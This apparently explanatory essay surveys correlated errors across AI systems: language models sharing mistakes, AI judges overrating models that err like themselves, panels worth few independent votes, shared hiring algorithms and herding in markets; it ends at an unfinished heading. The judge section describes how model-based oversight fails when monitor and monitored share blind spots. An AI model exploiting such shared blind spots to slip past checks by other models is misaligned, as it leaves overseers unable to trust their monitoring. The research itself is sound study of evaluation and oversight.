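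Some pairs of models made suspiciously similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. When both models were wrong, a customer comparing their answers would almost never have noticed.

Spiro found strongly correlated errors in forecasts too, after asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

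That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figure comes from other research on other questions. An event nobody could have foreseen also makes every forecaster err in the same direction, even if they think independently. Some of the surprises were avoidable, though. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model, although the users could follow the news while a question was open.

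Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus users' forecasts did not move measurably towards the models' answers beyond what their movement towards the truth would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled.

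### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human markers take too long. Shared errors distort the marks.

Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and marks another model's answer correct whenever the two answers match. The other model gets 70 right. Both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15. If each question has three wrong answers and the models pick among them at random, they match on 5 of those 15, and the judge awards 65 + 5 = 70 marks, the model's true score. If they match on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, as on HELM, they match on 9, and the judge awards 74. At the same 60% rate, a better model that gets 90 right, and makes 8 of its 10 errors on questions the judge also gets wrong, receives only about 83, because the judge marks it down on the 12 questions where it is right and the judge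 is wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that judges on the leaderboards overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Choosing a judge from another company only partly helps. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a much larger Llama model, made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, whichever company had made them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

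Models also learn less from each other when they make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when their mistakes before this training had differed from those of the weaker models.

A panel of language models can correct fewer errors than its size suggests, because its members often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the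 roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on this task, and less accurate than its best member on two similar ones.

In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. Anthropic's and Google's models had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Chinese models added little independence either. Removing DeepSeek's model made the panel slightly more independent, because its errors were among the most typical. Alibaba's Qwen model was the most accurate judge on this task, which is a good reason to include it even if it adds little independence.

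Adding many more judges to a panel barely helps. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 models was worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on the same kinds of task. Replacing one or two of a panel's strongest judges with weaker ones could make the panel more accurate and more independent, because the strong judges mostly duplicated one another.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is probably too high, because the human majority defined the correct answer. If most people misread a sentence, Kohli's method counts their answer as right and any model that disagrees as wrong.

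### Hard questions or shared training?

All these findings compare the models' errors with those expected of independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that how much the models appear to share errors depends heavily on how researchers set that expectation. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so the criticism is not hostile.

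A null model describes how the data would look if the models erred independently. The simplest kind uses only each model's accuracy. If two models are each right 80% of the time, it predicts that both will fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the questions. But suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Both models still average 80%, but even if they are unrelated, both fail on 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35², or 6.25%, of the questions. A researcher who used the simple null model would report a correlation of 0.14 between them. Hard inputs likewise made the students' missile programs fail together more often than independence would predict.

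Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty using item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates an ability for each test-taker and separate properties for each question:

probability of a right answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

The number d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 1.15, and a 65% chance with d = −0.11. Researchers estimate a, d and each model's ability from the record of right and wrong answers. They then subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and check whether the differences are still correlated between models. For the two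 unrelated models above, the correlation falls from 0.14 to zero.

Jo and colleagues applied this to the same two leaderboards. When they assumed that all questions were equally difficult, the models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When they gave each question its own difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Slightly negative values are unsurprising because the estimated difficulty reflects how the whole group did. If one model does worse on a question than the estimate predicts, others must have done better.

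### How a uniform group hides its uniformity

This correction depends on how hard a question is for a language model, which nobody knows in advance. Jo and colleagues had to infer the difficulty from how many models got the question wrong.

Suppose three identical models all fail on the same 20 of 100 questions. If difficulty is estimated from these models alone, 80 questions look easy and 20 look impossible, so difficulty explains every answer and the models show no excess correlation. If ten differently trained models are added and get most of those 20 questions right, the questions no longer look hard, and difficulty no longer explains why the three models all failed on them.

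When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models in the HELM data, the models hardly seemed correlated, although they probably share designs and training data. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 versions of a simpler kind of program that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Gayle Worf's diagnosis of T-cytoplasm corn likewise depended on having other corn to compare it with.

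Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any correlation. Statistics alone therefore cannot show whether a correlation is evidence of monoculture, and researchers have to decide which common causes should not count as monoculture. Jo and colleagues find some monoculture on Hugging Face, where the models are more varied than on HELM. The Hugging Face models fall into two groups that seem to reflect who built them and how, rather than what subjects they are good at. On HELM, Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models err independently or are too alike for monoculture to be detected.

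### Why the cause matters

Kim, Goel and their colleagues can fairly conclude that models fail together much more often than one would expect from their accuracy, so a second opinion from another model is worth less than it seems. Their results don't establish that shared training is the reason. Jo and colleagues show that question difficulty could explain much of the pattern, but they don't show that the models are independent.

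A joint failure does the same harm to the person relying on the models, whatever caused it. If every model overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, it makes no difference to the patient whether the danger was obscure or the models had all learned from the same misleading leaflet. The effective number of judges in Kohli's panel is therefore a good guide to how much protection the panel gives, even if hard questions caused all the correlation.

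The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If shared training caused it, a differently trained model or a person may give the right answer, and customers can switch to whoever does. If the question is too hard for everyone, customers have no better variant to select, and somebody has to work out the answer.

Measuring difficulty without using the models would help to separate the two. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences, and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But the pairs that people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and did not consider difficulty an important part of the explanation. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Jo and colleagues,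 so the size of the effect remains in dispute.

Newer models still share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. After adjusting for this, the average pair scored about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score accounts for questions with one tempting wrong answer, but it does not fully account for difficulty because it relies on each model's overall error rate.

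Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models would fail together from their ordinary writing. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, since two texts that share patterns compress better together, and corrected for how often each character appeared. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors on the tests, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. A customer could use this method to choose models that are less likely to make the same errors, without knowing how they were trained. Nobody has yet tested whether groups chosen this way make better decisions.

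### Training several models on one dataset

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, November 2026) shows when a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

Some failures come from gaps in the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but has unusual records. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. Such a dataset offers no evidence that people in the group are good borrowers, so all the models trained on it may reject the same people, however many the developer trains. If five lenders each collect their own 1,000 records, the chance that all five miss the group is only 0.7%. A single dataset of 5,000 records is equally unlikely to miss it. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases no training method can make up for the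 missing data.

Other failures come from chance within the training process, which usually starts from random numbers. Retraining on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues show this for training methods that are stable, meaning that a new dataset from the same source rarely changes the prediction as long as the random numbers stay the same. If q is the chance that one model gets a case wrong, and ρ is the chance that a new dataset changes the prediction, then for most datasets:

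chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, on at least 90% of datasets, five models all fail together at most 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time.

Under idealised conditions, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can both fail on the same input less often than a single model trained on all the data fails, even though each of the two is less accurate.

These theorems cover programs that make yes-or-no decisions, and they may not carry over to language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two AI judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Splitting the world's text between two developers would probably also make both of their models noticeably worse. Making models more independent reduces their accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy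 has little reason to do it.

### Many developers or few

More developers might supply some of the missing independence. The technologist Ramez Naam argues for this in the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), hoping that the whole AI community will "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Naam thinks that several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one, and that open-weight models improve safety further. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam adds that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

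Models that share errors are worse at checking each other than Naam's argument requires. In Kohli's panel, going from one judge to nine added little more than one effective vote. But developers differ in ways that these tests don't measure. A rival company has its own staff and methods of looking for faults, and a commercial reason to publicise the ones it finds. A sole developer might miss or hide a fault, and nobody else would have a similar model to compare with its own.

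People who favour a few tightly governed developers worry more about what each additional developer could release. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, rejects their conclusion but accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which also favours having many developers, lists the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology among the risks. One careless developer is enough to cause harms like these. If each developer has a 1% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 5% with five developers and 39% with fifty. Competition may also push developers to shorten their safety tests. An open-weight release is especially hard to undo, because nobody can recall the copies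 people have downloaded, and people can remove the safeguards from those copies.

The two sides are partly describing different failures. Adding developers makes it less likely that all of them overlook the same error, but more likely that one of them releases something harmful. The benefit levels off quickly when errors are correlated. At the correlation in Kohli's panel, no number of models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. The risk of a harmful release keeps growing with each new developer, though more slowly if developers tend to be careless at the same time and for the same reasons.

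How much this danger matters depends on whether people could recover from the worst release. Naam accepts that trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and would reconsider if convinced that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. The case for many developers is much stronger if the worst harm one model can do is serious but recoverable.

Researchers can also check a model without building a rival to it. A government could limit the number of companies that train the most dangerous models and still require them to give outside researchers access. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough money and computing power to compete with the companies. Outside researchers would find more faults if they used methods other than asking another language model. One could test this by planting known faults in a model, giving it to several companies and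 independent groups, and counting the faults that all of them miss.

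## Hiring with one shared algorithm

Shared errors also matter to job seekers, because many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 700 companies used HireVue's hiring tools in 2021, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. Hiring managers who judge applicants separately make plenty of mistakes, but when one turns down a good applicant, a competitor can profit by hiring that person. If every firm follows the same ranking, they may never find out that the applicant was good.

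### Two firms and a better ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse even if it ranks applicants more accurately than any firm could alone. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm chooses between its own private ranking and the algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

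Suppose there are three applicants, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. In one standard model of ranking errors, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. Say that each such pair makes a private ranking half as likely, and the algorithm's ranking 0.46 times as likely. A private ranking then puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. On average, a firm's hire is worth:

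| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 each would get if both kept their private rankings.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. With the shared algorithm, it has to take the second name on the list because the first applicant has already been hired, whereas a private ranking lets it make a new judgement. This makes no difference on average when the two rankings agree on who is best, but when they disagree, the firm can hire its own first choice, who is usually better than the second name on either list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has to hire two people. Under the conditions of their theorem,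 the committee should hire the first name on its list, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining applicants from scratch.

In this example, each firm loses only about 0.5%. Both firms choose the algorithm and lose by it only if it puts the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is less accurate, at least one firm does better with its private ranking, and if it is more accurate, both gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's other examples include losses of about 4% with two firms and under 0.2% with three. The loss can be much larger if some applicants would cost a firm more than they produce. With some kinds of ranking error, sharing does no harm, and a firm can do better with its competitor's ranking than with a separate one of equal accuracy.

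A loss of half a percent would also be hard to notice. Each firm would see that its algorithm ranks applicants better than its managers did, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Many firms

The advantage of separate rankings can be much larger when there are many firms, according to *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023). In the paper's model, an applicant's score is their true value plus a random error. Each firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. With separate rankings, one high score is enough to get a job, so whether an applicant is hired depends on their highest score.

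Suppose Ann's true value is 0.1 higher than Ben's, and each score's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. If each applicant gets one score, Ben scores higher about 40% of the time. If 25 firms score them separately, each applicant will very probably get at least one score that is nearly 0.5 too high, and Ben's highest score beats Ann's only about 3% of the time. As the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, although no firm ranks people accurately or tells the others what it knows. If the firms all share one score for each applicant, Ben still scores higher about 40% of the time, however many firms there are.

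This result depends on very large errors being rare. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that it reverses when they are common enough. An applicant's highest score then depends mostly on luck, and as the number of firms grows, all applicants become equally likely to get a job. Between these extremes, the number of firms makes little difference. If interviewers fall for confident frauds often enough, having many separate firms could make hiring worse. Using the many-firm result to argue for separate hiring therefore requires knowing how often firms greatly overrate applicants.

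Successful applicants may prefer the shared algorithm because every firm makes offers to the same people, so in the model everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Separate rankings also favor people who apply widely, since each application is another chance of a high score. In American college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. If some people can submit more applications than others, separate rankings become worse at picking out the best applicants.

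### People whom every system fails

Bommasani and colleagues worry less about firms than about applicants whom every algorithm rejects. They call this pattern outcome homogenization and measure it as a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, we would expect all three to fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail the same 2%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 20.

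To test whether shared parts raise this ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple programs on census and credit records. Programs trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than programs trained on separate samples, even though their average error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, for example, models built on the same one failed together less than models trained from scratch. The programs also failed the same individuals more consistently than the same racial groups, so a check for racial discrimination could miss the problem.

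Commercial systems fail together too. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined nine systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with three systems for each kind of task. The data covered 11 datasets and 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). Three of the datasets gave these results:

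| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Recognizing emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Competition did little for people whom all three systems failed. When one system improved, both of its rivals had also failed on 27% of the cases it could have corrected, but on only about 10% of the cases it did correct. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 78 such shared failures in one dataset and introduced 78 new ones. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the study, told Stanford HAI that vendors may not know their systems all fail the same people. A vendor that looks only at its own error rate would see an improvement.

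Models fail on the same cases partly because those cases are hard. Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors coincided more than the models' did. On images that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. But the models' errors coincided most on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' errors showed no such pattern.

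None of these tests used hiring decisions. Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, studied 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of eight American firms between 2014 and 2018. They trained a separate copy of Meta's language model Llama 2 on each firm's past decisions. The copies predicted whom a firm would call back about as well as simpler programs did, but only the copies showed a significant tendency to wrongly reject the same person at several firms. A rejection counted as wrong if the firm had called the person back, though a callback doesn't prove that the person was good at the job. The findings are preliminary and the paper doesn't report the size of the effect, but they fit the correlated résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues found among newer models.

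### The same number of jobs

If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not firms share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan use this point against the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. With a shared algorithm, a person rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at one firm moves to the top of the next firm's list. With separate rankings, a person whom every firm ranks second can go without a job if each firm ranks a different person first.

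This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed. It does not apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where every system could be right about everyone, so the joint failures that Toups and colleagues found are an additional harm. Hiring falls in between because, as Hedden and Raghavan accept, firms competing for the same few people may leave some jobs unfilled.

They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year. A decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking changes. When firms rank applicants separately, their rankings can change without changing who gets hired. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B still has no job.

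These examples show that separate firms can exclude the same person repeatedly, but not that they are as likely to do so as firms sharing one algorithm. In Peng and Garg's model, when there are many firms and large errors are rare, the same number of applicants go without jobs either way, but separate rankings leave out the weakest applicants while a shared algorithm leaves out some of the best. Hedden and Raghavan argue, however, that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one ranking determines who gets a job.

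### Options that nobody tries again

A firm finds out how good an employee is only by hiring them. If an algorithm underrates certain people and every firm turns them down, nobody collects the evidence that would correct it. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to a shared algorithm.

Computer scientists study the difficulty as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player chooses among several machines with unknown chances of paying out, and learns about a machine only by playing it. A greedy player always picks the machine with the best average so far. This makes sense for any single pull, but it can leave a better machine untried.

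Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B succeeds 40% of the time. People try each option once, then always choose the one with the higher average. The probability that A fails and B succeeds on the first tries is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In that case, A's average is 0. B's average can fall but never reach 0, because it already includes a success, so nobody tries A again.

If three groups run their own first trials and keep their results separate, the chance that all three make this mistake is 0.16³, or about 0.4%. Each group still has a 16% chance of making it, so separation helps only if somebody compares the groups. At least one will usually still be using A, and the others can copy it. Without a comparison, groups using B can stay stuck with it.

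Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, over a long enough period, sharing information makes missing the better option more likely. Their proof uses conditions that are harder on separate groups. All the groups see the same first trials, so a bad start can mislead every one of them, as it would in the example above. After that, each group sees only its own results, and it eventually settles on one option for good. Suppose that, after a particular start, a group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option. If everyone shares information, there is in effect one group, and it settles on the worse option 20% of the time. Three separate groups all do so only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. If some settle on A and others on B, an observer who pools their results will see more and more trials of both options and can tell which is better. In simulations of 1,000 choices, having more groups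 also made failure less likely.

The theorem's assumption that everyone is greedy is pessimistic, because Google and other platforms explore on purpose. A well-known method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus shrinks as people try that option. In the example, the bonus would soon lead people to try A again. Hedden and Raghavan report that when researchers applied this method to one large company's hiring records, it selected a more diverse set of applicants than greedy methods did. But a recruiter who pays for the best available applicants today may not want to interview applicants whose quality is uncertain so that the vendor's other customers get better advice next year.

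When users differ, some may explore without meaning to. Suppose that 5% of people in the shared system always choose A, perhaps because it suits their tastes. In 1,000 choices they would try A about 50 times and succeed about 30 times. A's average, including the unlucky first trial, would rise to about 59%, compared with B's 40%, and everyone else would switch to A. A shared algorithm is therefore most likely to get stuck on the worse option when its users all want the same thing and all follow its advice.

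Competition for employees also forces some exploration. Two firms cannot hire the same person at once, so firms with the same ranking have to hire people further down it, and they learn about everyone they hire. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 applicants and 200 rounds of hiring. Each firm began with five trial results for every applicant, either the same five as the other firms or its own, and after each round all firms learned how every hire had done. Firms that started with separate results still hired better people over the 200 rounds than firms that started with the same ones, and their combined results showed more accurately who the best applicants were.

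### One algorithm built from many

The shared algorithm in these comparisons produces only one assessment of each applicant, whereas separate firms produce many. A vendor could combine those assessments in an ensemble, a single decision rule built from several models or judges. Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 1,000 applicants. The firms' errors in judging an applicant were typically half as large as the differences in ability between applicants. The ensemble gave every firm the average of all the firms' scores. Firms using the ensemble hired the best people, firms using their own separate rankings came a close second, and firms using the ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

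The ensemble won because it used all the information in every decision. With 25 firms and independent errors, averaging reduces the typical error to a fifth of its original size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces it only to about 57%. Correlation would also weaken the case for separate rankings, which rely on firms making different mistakes.

In the simulation with 200 rounds, an ensemble that pooled all the firms' starting information hired much better people than either alternative. It also did about as well as separate firms at revealing the best applicants. A single algorithm can therefore explore enough, at least when firms compete for the same people and the algorithm starts with many independent opinions.

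An ensemble can also be harder to cheat. Suppose an applicant can either learn a trick that adds 10 points on one test or improve their skills and gain 4 points on every test. If all firms rely on that one test, the trick is worth more. If they all rely on the average of five different tests, the trick adds only 2 points and improving skills adds 4. If five firms each use a different test, the applicant might still learn the trick and concentrate on the one firm where it works.

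All of this assumes that there is one true ranking of applicants by merit. If firms need different kinds of people, averaging their opinions throws away useful information. An applicant who would be excellent for one firm and mediocre for 24 others gets a mediocre score everywhere.

### Who would supply the separate judgements

A vendor building an ensemble from hiring managers' judgements would have to ask the managers about each applicant, which Hedden and Raghavan admit might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. An ensemble of algorithms needs several teams to collect different data, such as personality tests or work samples, and to keep their models up to date. Training several models on one vendor's records would be cheaper, but they would all lack any information missing from those records.

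Each firm would also be tempted to rely on the others' assessments. Suppose 25 firms contribute independent scores, each with a typical error of 0.5. The ensemble's typical error is then 0.100. If one firm stops assessing applicants, the error rises only to 0.102, and that firm saves the cost of its assessments. Every other firm can reason the same way, but if all but one stop, the error returns to 0.5. American states face the same temptation when they can copy one another's policy trials.

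Hedden and Raghavan think market forces would limit the damage. If everyone relies on one narrow algorithm, a firm that looks elsewhere can find good people its competitors overlooked. They cite in support Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026). *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* studies firms that choose freely among private and shared sources of advice. When no firm can gain by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choice of sources.

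The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. If the person a firm would hire under the best arrangement has already been hired by another firm, that person's value is already in the actual total. If the person is still available, the firm could switch to the source it would use under the best arrangement and, on average, hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well. One of these two cases accounts for at least half of the best possible total, so the actual total must be at least half of the best possible total.

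The guarantee assumes that no applicant has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how biased the sources can be, there is no limit on the loss. Losing half the possible value would also be serious, although typical losses may be much smaller.

A bigger limitation is that the guarantee takes the available sources as given. If firms dismiss their recruiters and nobody can judge applicants without the shared algorithm, the best possible choice of sources gets worse too. The guarantee still holds, but against a worse benchmark. Competition gives a firm a reason to rebuild its own judgement but also a reason to keep the results private, which would help preserve separate rankings but do little to provide rankings for an ensemble.

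### Interviewing some applicants at random

Creel prefers a simpler remedy, which is for individual firms to add some randomness to their screening. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to 20 firms that use one algorithm, and each firm can interview 100 of them. Each firm interviews the top 80 and draws 20 more at random from the other 920, instead of interviewing the top 100. Someone outside the top 80 then has about a 2% chance of an interview at any one firm, but a 36% chance of at least one interview across all 20.

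The draws have to be separate, because if the vendor makes one draw and sends the same 20 names to every firm, each person's chance of an interview stays at about 2%. If 46 of the 920 are good people whom the algorithm underrates, separate draws would give about 16 of them an interview, compared with just one under a common draw. If firms hired some of them and they did well, the vendor could correct their scores, and those of similar people, without knowing why the algorithm had underrated them.

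Some people also favour lotteries because they consider them fair. The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have unequal claims, each should get a chance in proportion to their claim. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a lottery can easily be further from this ideal than a fixed ranking. If one applicant deserves a 90% chance and another 10%, always choosing the stronger one is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. Their reply counts against giving everyone the same chance, but much less against a draw among applicants whose scores are nearly equal.

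Random interviews take time, and most of the people in the draw will probably be weaker than those they replace. The firm bears this burden itself, while its competitors may benefit from what the vendor learns. The vendor could offset some of the burden by offering a discount to firms that take part. It could also favour applicants about whom the algorithm is most uncertain, since interviewing someone whose weaknesses are already well known would add very little information.

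## Trading and freight markets run by similar AI agents

Two firms cannot hire the same applicant, so even firms that share an algorithm have to try people further down its list. Freight markets have a similar limit, because a full truck cannot take another load. But in financial markets, thousands of traders can buy the same stock on the same morning, pushing up its price. This difference affects whether a market can correct a mistake that most of its participants share.

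### How disagreement corrects a price

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) uses a simple model of how prices combine what different traders know. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time, each with a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They buy if the hint points to 100 and sell if it points to 0. A dealer, called the market maker, sets the price at 50 and adjusts it after every trade to match the new probability that the asset is worth 100.

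One purchase raises the price to 70, a second raises it to 84.5, and a sale then brings it back to 70. If eight traders have independent hints, the price ends up on the right side of 50 about 81% of the time and on the wrong side 6%.

Suppose instead that all eight traders use the same AI model to interpret the news, so they all get the same hint and all buy or all sell. The hint is wrong 30% of the time. When it wrongly leads them to buy a worthless asset, the price reaches 99.9, because the market maker treats their orders as eight independent opinions.

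Anyone who knew the price was too high could sell at 99.9 and make a large profit once the truth came out. Traders who are right gain money to back their next opinion, while those who are wrong have less to trade with. This process selects among opinions, but only if some trader disagrees and can afford to wait.

### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some very successful hedge funds suddenly lost a lot of money. The funds used statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, often with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo cite press reports of losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date. They also quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be practically impossible, so the risk models had probably left something out.

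The quantitative funds may not have accounted for one another. The blog post *The quants of August* (2007) summarizes the explanation Khandani and Lo proposed. Many funds held similar positions and had borrowed heavily. Trouble in the credit markets forced some of them to sell shares to meet their lenders' demands for cash, which moved prices against every other fund with the same positions.

Borrowing makes this much worse. A fund with $100 million of its own money and $800 million of shares loses $8 million if the shares fall by 1%. To bring its holdings back to eight times its own money, it has to sell $56 million of shares. If ten such funds hold the same shares, they sell $560 million, the price falls again, and they all have to sell more.

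The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares, and found signs that funds had been selling since July. They identify a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They think market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers. They describe these conclusions as conjectures.

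Prices partly recovered on 10 August, but funds that had already cut their positions missed some of the gain. Selection worked badly that week, since it probably hurt the funds with the most debt more than those with the worst judgement about shares. The funds failed together without sharing an AI model, because separate firms had arrived at similar strategies and none could see how many others had done the same.

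### Central bank warnings and the models firms use

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI could cause a similar episode. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading firms might come to rely on the same few models or datasets, or design their own models in similar ways. The firms could then take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee also said AI might make markets safer by helping firms manage their risks and by personalizing investments, which could make portfolios less alike.

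The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, raised the same concern in its annual report of June 2026. The report's discussion of AI was mostly about productivity and the investment boom, but in one sentence the bank called for supervisors to see more of how firms use AI, so that they could detect correlated positions, herding and possible collusion.

In 2025, the models that traders used were less uniform than the scenario assumes. The high-frequency traders and quantitative hedge funds that the Bank of England consulted mostly built their own models, and no technique was generally better than the rest. Fully autonomous trading did not appear to be widespread. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms bought large language models from outside vendors, but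 used them for work such as writing code and finding information.

The committee was still not very worried a year later. In April it concluded that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, as quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026). That month, the Bank was running simulations of AI risks, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

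Firms build their own models, but this is only partly reassuring because the funds of 2007 were separate firms too. Private investors may be more exposed if they ask the same few chatbots what to buy. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) notes there is still little evidence on whether this makes them trade alike.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

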